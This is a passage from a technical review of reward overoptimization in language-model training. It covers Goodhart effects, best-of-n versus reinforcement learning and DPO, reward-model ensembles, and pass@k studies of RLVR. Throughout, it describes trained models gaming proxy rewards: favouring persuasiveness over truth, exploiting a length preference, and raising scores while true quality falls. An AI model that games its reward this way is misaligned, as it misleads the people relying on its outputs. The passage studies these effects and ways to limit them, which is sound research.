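Raters measure only persuasiveness. Average truth rises linearly with persuasiveness, with slope 1/(1 + (w_C·σ_C/(w_A·σ_A))²), so filtering for persuasiveness also raises average truth. (The comment omits the square in this formula.)

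Suppose an output's truth is the weighted sum of A and B, and its persuasiveness is the weighted sum of B and C. A, B and C are independent normal variables with means of 1, 1 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, and their weights sum to 1. When each weight is 1/3, persuasiveness averages 1 and truth averages 0.67. Keeping roughly the most persuasive 4% of outputs raises average persuasiveness to 2 and average truth to 1.17. If training instead changes only the weights, average persuasiveness is highest when C has all the weight. It again reaches 2, but average truth falls to 0.

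Truth and persuasiveness have a correlation of 0.5 across outputs, yet training lowers truth from the first step. The correlation comes from random variation in A, which filtering can exploit. Training instead changes the weights, and the quickest way to increase persuasiveness is to move weight from B to C.

The result depends on which submodule is most persuasive. If A averages 2 and C averages 1, training moves all the weight to A, and truth reaches 2. Filtering to the same persuasiveness gives a truth of only 1.5. Marks also noted that filtering can require far too many samples. If C averaged 10 in the first version, fewer than one in 10⁴⁰ of the original outputs would be as persuasive as the trained model's average output.

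Erik Jenner gave a simpler example with two positively correlated normal variables, one of them the proxy. Picking the pair with the highest proxy value out of 1,000 also tends to give a high value of the other variable. Shifting only the proxy's mean, so that a typical draw scores as high as the old 99.9th percentile, would not improve the other variable. In the standard example from earlier, where V and X are independent with equal variance, best-of-1,000 raises true quality by 2.29, while shifting only the error to get the same proxy score leaves true quality unchanged.

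Buck replied that the optimum of training with a KL penalty is a tilted version of the base model, so such training should cause no more of this problem than best-of-n. The standard example supports this. Shifting only the error takes 10.5 nats of KL divergence, while tilting reaches the same average score with 5.2, so a KL penalty favours tilting, which also improves quality. But Buck was not fully satisfied with an argument that relied on the penalty.

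Another commenter, paulfchristiano, pointed out that the three-submodule model cannot represent the filtered distribution. With a KL penalty, the mismatch can arise only from such a limit on the model, but without the penalty, the outcome depends on the details of gradient descent. Marks agreed that the model was too restricted, but doubted that a real network could closely match a tilted distribution either. Marks also doubted that the example explained the overoptimization seen in experiments, since overoptimization also occurs with best-of-n.

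Jenner objected that sufficiently strong filtering can also destroy the correlation. Filtering may look safer only because people rarely filter hard enough to get answers rated as highly as a trained model's. In reply, davidad expected that some answers would be both as approved and as useful as possible. Jenner was less sure, because raters may prefer simple answers, and the simplest answer that looks right may tend to be false. In that case, quality falls at the highest ratings under both methods.

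The reply about the KL-regularized optimum is correct, but a weak penalty does little to push training toward that optimum. With β = 0.001, a distribution ten nats from the optimum loses only 0.01 points. With no penalty and a top score of 1, every distribution that always scores 1 is equally optimal, so a model that repeats a single right answer does as well as one that keeps the base model's full variety of right answers. The outcome then depends on the path training takes, which is what the forum examples are about.

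### Why a path can turn against the true goal

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the turn geometrically. It considers agents that move through a finite set of states by choosing actions. It represents each policy as a vector of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's average total reward is the dot product of this vector and the vector of rewards. The achievable frequency vectors fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners correspond to policies that never randomize.

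The path starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, the true reward rises as well. Eventually the path hits a face of the polytope and turns along it. The new direction is the proxy's projection onto that face, which may point away from the true reward.

A single choice among three outputs is enough to show this:

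| Output | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 2 |
| c | 3 | 0.5 |

Suppose the three start out equally likely, so average quality is 0.83. The path of steepest ascent first moves probability from a mostly to c, until a reaches zero, b is at 40% and c is at 60%. This raises average quality to 1.10. From there, the only way to raise the score is to move probability from b to c, which lowers average quality until it reaches 0.5, when c has all the probability.

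Karwowski and colleagues use the same geometry to decide when to stop training. If the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, a direction is sure to improve the true reward only if its angle to the proxy is less than 90° − θ. Equivalently, its proxy gain per unit of distance must exceed sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. Training should stop as soon as the gain drops below that level. On a steepest-ascent path the gain per unit of distance never increases, so later steps would also fall below it.

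In the three-output example, the angle is 65°, so the gain must exceed 0.91 of the proxy's length. The gain is 1.00 on the first segment and 0.33 on the second, so the rule stops exactly where quality peaks. Lengths and angles here ignore any constant added to every output, since it favours none of them.

The paper tested the account on small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables. Each run used ten proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to nearly unrelated. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment's type and size. It stops training when any reward within the angle could decline, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The rule also requires a reliable bound on the angle and an estimate of the frequency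 vector, which would be hard to obtain for a language model.

These experiments do not show that training departs from conditioning. Karwowski and colleagues computed policies at different strengths of regularization, and one of their two methods adds a bonus for randomness, which has the same effect as a KL penalty towards random behaviour. In the three-output example, tilting would also eventually move probability from b to c. However, the geometry also applies to restricted models. In the three-submodule example, the possible weights form a triangle, and the angle between truth and persuasiveness on that triangle is 150°, so truth falls before the path reaches any edge.

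### Does training only reweight what the base model can do?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks a final answer or runs tests. This removes much of the proxy error and makes it easier to see what training does to the distribution. The main evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested it on those problems and 821 others. The figures are percentages.

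| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on single attempts improved greatly, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts slowly declined. Five other algorithms, including PPO, gave similar results. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes existing solutions easier to sample and adds no fundamentally new reasoning. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, the base model could solve 23 and a trained version could solve 19, all among those 23. For two problems, the base model also assigned high probability to solutions that the trained model wrote.

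Exact conditioning on correctness would have done better on both pass@1 and pass@256. The model would always solve every training problem that the base model solved within 256 attempts, so pass@1 would be at least 67.2%. Even a weaker form of conditioning could not have lowered pass@256, but the actual run had a net loss of about 58 of the 2,000 training problems.

Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. The optimum of the penalized objective preserves the relative odds among right answers, so the drop in pass@128 must come from the way training proceeds.

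Bagirov and colleagues report a more extreme failure, in which training reduced the outcome it rewarded. When they rewarded their coding model only for passing every test, instead of for the fraction of tests passed, pass@1 on CodeContests fell from 0.211 to 0.092, and pass@128 fell from 0.541 to 0.227. They attribute this kind of result to sparse rewards, which give the model little to learn from.

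Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k credits right answers reached by faulty reasoning. Here the checked answer is the proxy for sound reasoning, the true quality. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model on recent contest problems at every k up to 1,024.

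Their theory explains why rewarding right answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. Under GRPO, sound attempts then have an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. But every right answer gets the same positive advantage, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Conditioning on a right answer would therefore raise the share of sound attempts from 20% to 69%, but no further. To exceed 69%, a trained model would have to favour sound reasoning among equally scored answers.

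Conditioning would also make the trained model beat the base model at every k, because it makes sound and correct attempts more common. So the result weakens the evidence that training removes abilities, but it doesn't prove that training adds new ones. Lucky answers cannot explain the whole decline. Yue and colleagues also found the curves crossing in programming, where guessing rarely passes all the tests. They then read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25.

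In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) blame the decline on continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 1/8, its pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on its most common solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data in their run, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

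They then gave most of the weight to problems that the model failed in all eight attempts. The update on such a problem only makes the sampled wrong answers less likely. The table compares pass@256 for this method and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm.

| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | Reweighted problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
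| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The method removes the loss, but only AIME shows a large gain, and ten points on AIME is just three problems. The method's pass@1 was lower than GRPO's on all four benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues also found that ordinary training lets a model solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, although it loses more problems than it gains. They count these gains as new reasoning ability, but amplifying a low existing success rate could also produce them. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of no successes in 256 attempts. Raising the rate to 1% gives a 92% chance of at least one success.

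A model trained with standard GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, because all the scores equal their average and every advantage is zero. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding a teacher's solutions. In each of three rounds, they found the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on the teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain shows that the limit can move, but not that reinforcement learning alone would move it, because part of the information came from a teacher.

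*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only on tasks that pre-training had not covered heavily, and only when the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Standard mathematics and coding benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that pre-training has covered heavily. The open models in this dispute have at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to much larger training runs.

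On long problems, amplifying a model's existing skills can also give it new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length, so improving existing steps lets the model reach solutions that were previously inaccessible. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Eight samples of the original problem would almost never include a success to reinforce, but training on easier problems can improve the same steps, and the improvement can carry over because the model uses the same parameters for both.

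## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning measured on the same reward models

To compare how reinforcement learning and best-of-n divide a gain in proxy score between true quality and proxy error, researchers have to run both against the same proxy and track true quality throughout. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022, and most later measurements use their design.

### A large reward model in place of people

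"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement, because human ratings cost too much for the number of measurements needed. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, with best-of-n and separately with PPO, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty.

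One of the test questions was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n gave these answers:

| n | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score fluctuates on a single question and follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many. In the last row, the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, even though the sponge is the usual answer, so the gold score is itself a proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

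### Two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gain in average gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β take different values for each method and each proxy. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted best. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran a new test up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula is less trustworthy near the start, where its slope is infinite.

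Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. If best-of-n peaked at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples, its gain would fall to zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million.

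Larger proxies had smaller values of β, while a single α fitted the reinforcement learning runs for every proxy size. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

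### What the coefficients measure

Gao and colleagues interpret α in terms of regressional Goodhart. Average proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d under both methods. If the gold score also grew in proportion to d, but more slowly, the difference in slope would be the steady loss to noise described by the Gaussian split. They attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the outputs move away from the proxy's training data.

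The best-of-n law fits this interpretation well, because conditioning produces the same formula from a simple quality curve. Suppose the base model's proxy scores are standard normal and the quality curve is a parabola, m(u) = au − bu². Exponential tilting moves the scores up by √2·d and leaves their spread unchanged, so average quality changes by

√2·a·d − 2b·d²,

which has the form d(α − βd). The slope of the quality curve at the base average sets α, and its downward bend sets β. Best-of-n also narrows the spread of scores, so the match is only approximate there.

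For reinforcement learning, the two coefficients don't separate regressional from extremal loss as cleanly. Below 1 nat, ln d is negative, so the term meant to measure extremal loss adds to the gold score. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats would also change α by an amount that depends on β, so α cannot be a pure measure of regressional loss, even though the formula may describe the curve accurately.

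Gao and colleagues also used the law to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh preferences during training. Suppose developers train a new proxy k times and each round covers a distance d/k. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Fresh labels then recover β·d·ln k of the loss but do not affect the part that α describes. This is extrapolated from runs with a single proxy, and it must fail for large k because the fitted law breaks down at short distances.

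### Training spends more KL for the same gain

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and to overoptimize. Best-of-n chooses among the outputs of a fixed model, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step updates the model from the previous step, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The ideal solution of KL-regularized reinforcement learning doesn't need this extra KL, because tilting reaches any given average score at the lowest possible KL. The extra KL therefore comes from how training changes a network.

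A standard identity shows where it can go. The KL divergence between two output distributions is the sum of two parts:

KL(π‖π0) = KL between their score distributions + average KL within each score level.

Reweighting outputs by score alone preserves the relative odds of outputs with equal scores, so all of the KL comes from the change in the score distribution. Suppose the base and trained models' scores are both normal, and the trained model's average is three base-model standard deviations higher. The change in the score distribution then contributes 4.5 nats if the spread stays the same, and 6.3 nats if it shrinks to a tenth. Any KL beyond that must come from changes among outputs with equal scores. PPO's KL is much larger, which is strong evidence that PPO doesn't act like conditioning the output distribution on score.

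When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike. Much of what PPO changed at equal scores, perhaps including its phrasing, therefore seems to have made little difference to average quality. However, PPO began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so it needed a larger increase in proxy score to match best-of-n, but it later peaked at a higher gold score.

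These remaining differences could mean that training altered the quality curve, first for the worse and then for the better. They could also arise under pure conditioning, because two methods with the same average proxy score may spread their scores differently. With the parabolic curve, average quality equals m at the average score minus b times the variance, so a method with a wider spread has a larger gap at the same average. If PPO's scores were more spread out than best-of-n's early in training and less spread out later, the curves would cross this way. Separating the two explanations would require comparing gold scores among outputs with the same proxy score on the same prompt, but Gao and colleagues compared averages.

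### The KL penalty as early stopping

Adding a KL penalty let PPO reach a higher proxy score at a given KL, as expected if the penalty pushes training towards the tilted optimum. But the gold score at that KL did not measurably improve, so the additional proxy score was essentially all error. The penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL, and it affected the gold score much as stopping an unpenalized run early would.

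Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. Lambert instead writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, though the model may need more steps to reach that KL.

Gao and colleagues plotted scores during training, but a model partway through a run may not have the best reward available at its current KL. Comparing best-of-n with an unfinished PPO run therefore mixes the effect of the method with the effect of stopping early. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to another study that drew its curves this way, and they trained a separate model roughly to convergence for each penalty strength.

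### How the peak depends on the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave higher gold scores, but the coefficients did not follow a clean trend. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a law in which the height of the peak, the best achievable gain, grows with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

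Their theory treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation σ. If a selection method has a budget of K nats and the preference data contain M comparisons, the gain in average quality is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound combines two limits. A budget of K nats can raise the average of a normal variable by at most σ√(2K), which is also what tilting by true quality would achieve. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and they reveal nothing about any other response, so no method can expect to do better than picking the best relevant response among those 2M. The average maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

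Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives the complete ranking. The theory suggests letting K grow in step with ln M. Since the KL of best-of-n is roughly ln n − 1, the number of samples could then grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The theory explains why the gain has a ceiling, but not why quality later falls. In the construction, the proxy score is the expected true quality given the comparisons, so m(u) = u and stronger selection never lowers expected true quality. Quality falls only if the proxy makes systematic mistakes at high scores, as trained reward models do.

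Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 pairs of answers labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n, and the highest that exponential tilting reached at any strength. The table gives the share of variation (R²) that a straight line in √(ln M) explains across ten values of M.

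| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

Growth in proportion to M or √M clearly does not fit the data. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, those formulas reach an R² of only 0.571 and 0.803. Plain ln M is much harder to rule out, with an R² of 0.990 in the same setting. With noisy labels, it fits slightly better than √(ln M) for the smallest proxy but slightly worse for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Returns diminish quickly under either formula. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

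Aouad and colleagues did the tilting without any training, by giving each of the 8,192 sampled responses a weight proportional to the exponential of its proxy score and computing the weighted average gold score. Both columns of the table therefore describe score-only reweightings of the same samples, evaluated on the same quality curve, so close agreement is expected. The experiment did not test whether policy-gradient training follows the same law, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work. The pool also limits the tilting. No response can become more than 8,192 times as likely, and an exploit that the base model produces once in a million samples will almost never be in the pool for a given prompt.

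### What counts as equal pressure

Which method overoptimizes more can depend on whether the comparison holds KL, proxy score or compute equal.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL works well for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing methods, since changes unrelated to the score can also increase KL. Published KL figures may not even measure the same thing. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the exact-looking formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. For PPO, they averaged half the squared log-probability ratio because the ordinary estimate was noisy and could come out negative. This average is close to the true KL for small changes, but for a tilt of normally distributed scores with a true KL of 10 nats, it is 60 when computed on whole answers. Coste and colleagues caution that their two KL scales are not comparable.

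Proxy score is a more natural measure, since both methods optimize it. It works only when the methods use the same reward model, and only over scores that both can reach. Best-of-n reaches its limit first, because each additional nat of KL divergence requires about 2.7 times as many samples.

Compute matters most to someone paying for the system, but which method applies more pressure per GPU-hour depends on how many questions the system will answer. A deployed best-of-n system must generate new samples for every question, while a trained model has done most of its computation in advance. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 42 GPU-minutes per prompt, for 8.4 nats of selection.

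Even within one algorithm, the pressure can differ between runs that use equal compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examined how to divide a fixed reinforcement learning budget between sampling more answers per problem and taking more update steps. On easy problems, the worst of four attempts scored highest with many samples per problem, while the best of four did better with fewer. On hard problems the pattern reversed.

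Wahi's five-output example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It includes best-of-n, tilting (which stands in for flexible training), and a restricted method meant to resemble prompt optimization. The restricted method multiplies the base probabilities of outputs a to e by exp(t·f), where f is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, and t must stay between −2 and 2. It can only move probability along the fixed ordering given by f.

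Proxy A, the original, overrates the rare outputs d and e. Proxy B, the second, gives its highest score, 0.90, to the common but worthless output a. The table shows each method's average true quality at the strongest setting Wahi considers, and then at equal proxy scores. The base model's average quality is 0.31.

| Method | Proxy A, strongest setting | Proxy A, proxy score 0.79 | Proxy B, strongest setting | Proxy B, proxy score 0.87 |
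|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Best-of-n | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Restricted method | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At the strongest settings, the restricted method looks by far the safest under proxy A, because it cannot concentrate on the rare exploit e, while best-of-4,096 returns e almost every time. Moving the error to a common output, *a*, removes that protection. The restricted method then does worse than tilting, because *a* is at one end of the restricted method's ordering and is easy to reach.

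At equal proxy scores, the restricted method is the worst of the three under both proxies. It appeared safe under proxy A because it applied less pressure. Best-of-n is slightly better than tilting under proxy A, but tilting is clearly better under proxy B. Proxy B scores the excellent output c at 0.85, just below a's score, and tilting takes the size of that gap into account, while best-of-n uses only the ranking.

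In this example every output has its own score, so any change in probabilities counts as a reweighting by score alone. The differences come entirely from how each method distributes probability over the same quality curve. Similar differences in real experiments therefore don't show by themselves that a method departs from conditioning.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. This replaces the proxy without changing the optimization method, so it should help any method to the extent that it reduces the proxy's error.

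How much it can reduce the error depends on how far the members' errors agree. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J).

In the standard example, where quality and error both have variance 1, half of any gain in proxy score is true quality. Averaging five models with uncorrelated errors would raise that share to 83%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises only to 63%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%. Afrin and Shihab (2026) also prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the members' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share. For example, if every model adds a point for padding, the differences between their scores stay the same.

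Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models under both best-of-n and PPO. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues with openly available models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies in the main experiments had 44 million. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

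With best-of-n, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples. The plain average still overoptimized when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. With PPO, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and that penalty reduced performance considerably.

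Training can reach outputs that the base model would hardly ever produce, including ones that all five reward models overrate, so PPO may find errors that best-of-n misses. But PPO may instead have applied more pressure, since the best-of-n runs stopped at 8.4 nats and Coste and colleagues did not match the two methods on proxy score.

Their sample answers are more direct evidence that the two methods exploit a reward model differently. When the prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle, best-of-n with a single reward model gave a short answer that digressed to flights from San Francisco. PPO with a single reward model produced a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The reward models had apparently learned to favour length, and PPO could exploit this preference much further than best-of-n, which only selects among ordinary answers.

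Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and turned each into five reward models per task. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two with different pretraining picked different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time. Agreement fell further during reinforcement learning. Under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, ensembles whose members had separate pretraining were more robust than ensembles whose members shared it.

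Even those ensembles kept the errors that all their members shared. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for overall quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. The shared error probably came from the preference data, which separate pretraining does not change.

Later work has found the same benefit and limit. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score under PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. A single reward model with three output heads did about as well as three separate models while using far fewer computing resources. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to satisfy a panel of four language models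 from different developers, including the model being trained. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems improved at first, then declined while the panel's average score kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab measured the effect under best-of-32 on similar problems, where a correct final answer counts as true quality. Averaging five judges raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and clearly reduced how much the winning score overstated quality. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores selected reliably better answers than the plain average. The small model that wrote the answers was correct on only 3% of attempts, so for 59% of the prompts, even a perfect judge would have had no correct answer to choose among the 32 candidates.

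## Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of answers that raters have compared, without the separate reward model that ensembles are meant to improve. DPO still has a proxy score, which is implicit in the model's own probabilities.

### Turning the tilting formula around

The exact optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning is the exponential tilt π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(U(y)/β)/Z. Solving for the score gives

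U(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·ln Z.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes this rearrangement as DPO's key insight. The optimal model's probabilities determine the scores, apart from the constant β·ln Z. Nobody can compute this constant, because Z is a sum over every possible text. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so the constant cancels.

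For a model π_θ in training, the implicit reward of an output is therefore

r_θ(y) = β·ln(π_θ(y)/π0(y)).

DPO looks for the parameters that make the raters' actual choices most probable. It minimizes the average over all pairs of

−ln σ(r_θ(y_w) − r_θ(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Developers train ordinary reward models with the same loss, and DPO simply puts the implicit reward in the reward model's place.

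A small β turns modest preferences into very large changes in probability. Before training, every implicit reward is zero and the model predicts each choice with 50% confidence. To predict a choice with 73% confidence, the implicit rewards of the two answers must differ by one point. With β = 0.1, this means the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one must grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

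### The proxy and its error

The implicit reward is the obvious candidate for the proxy score, but with it the test for conditioning can't tell models apart. Rearranging the reward's definition gives π_θ(y) = π0(y)·exp(r_θ(y)/β), which holds for any π_θ that gives probability only to outputs the base model can produce. Even a badly broken model of this kind is an exponential tilt of the base model by its own implicit reward. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that a model is always optimal for the regularized objective that its own implicit reward defines.

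A meaningful test needs a score independent of the trained model, such as one from the reward model that best fits the same comparisons. DPO's implicit reward can be wrong because the comparisons are mistaken or too few, which would mislead any reward model. It can also be wrong because the network assigns rewards that the comparisons do not support.

In the ideal case, the comparisons cover every output, the network can represent any distribution, and training finds the exact minimum. The implicit reward then equals the fitted reward up to a constant, and the trained model is the base model tilted by the fitted reward. DPO therefore acts as conditioning and, as is known of tilting, is vulnerable to rare outputs that the proxy greatly overrates. Even then, the proxy error would disappear only with unlimited comparisons from raters whose choices follow true quality by the Bradley–Terry formula.

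With limited data, DPO ignores the uncertainty in its reward estimates, even when it fits the data exactly. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers, the first with a slightly higher estimated reward but a much less certain estimate. The second answer is the more sensible choice, but DPO favours the first, as reinforcement learning on the same estimates would.

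### Outputs that no rater compared

Raters compare only a tiny fraction of the possible outputs. If we draw a line between every two outputs that some rater compared, the lines join the outputs into groups, and an output that no rater saw is a group by itself. The loss depends only on relative odds within each group, so it doesn't constrain how much probability each group receives.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, illustrate this with three outputs. One rater prefers y1 to y2, another prefers y2 to y1, and nobody compares y3 with anything. If δ is the gap between the implicit rewards of y1 and y2, the total loss is −ln σ(δ) − ln σ(−δ), which is smallest at δ = 0. If the base model makes all three equally likely, any distribution that gives y1 and y2 equal probability reaches this minimum. Suppose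 that y1 and y2 each have a true quality of 0.8 and y3 has 0.1:

| Probabilities of y1, y2, y3 | Total loss | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.386 | 0.57 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.386 | 0.80 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 1.386 | 0.17 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.386 | 0.10 |

The last row is a limit, because the odds between two outputs are undefined when both have zero probability. A model can get arbitrarily close to it without changing the loss. Training can therefore raise the probability of an output that nobody scored. A separate reward model would have no more information about y3, but it would give y3 a definite score, and an explicit KL penalty would then limit how far that score could move the model.

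This can happen without conflicting labels. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) considers a preferred answer with a base probability of 0.4 and a rejected one with 0.1. Moving them to 0.8 and 0.02 makes the preferred answer 40 times as likely as the rejected one. Moving them to 0.04 and 0.001 gives the same ratio but leaves 96% of the probability to answers outside the pair. The loss is the same in both cases, and driving the rejected answer's probability to zero minimizes it whatever happens to the preferred answer's probability.

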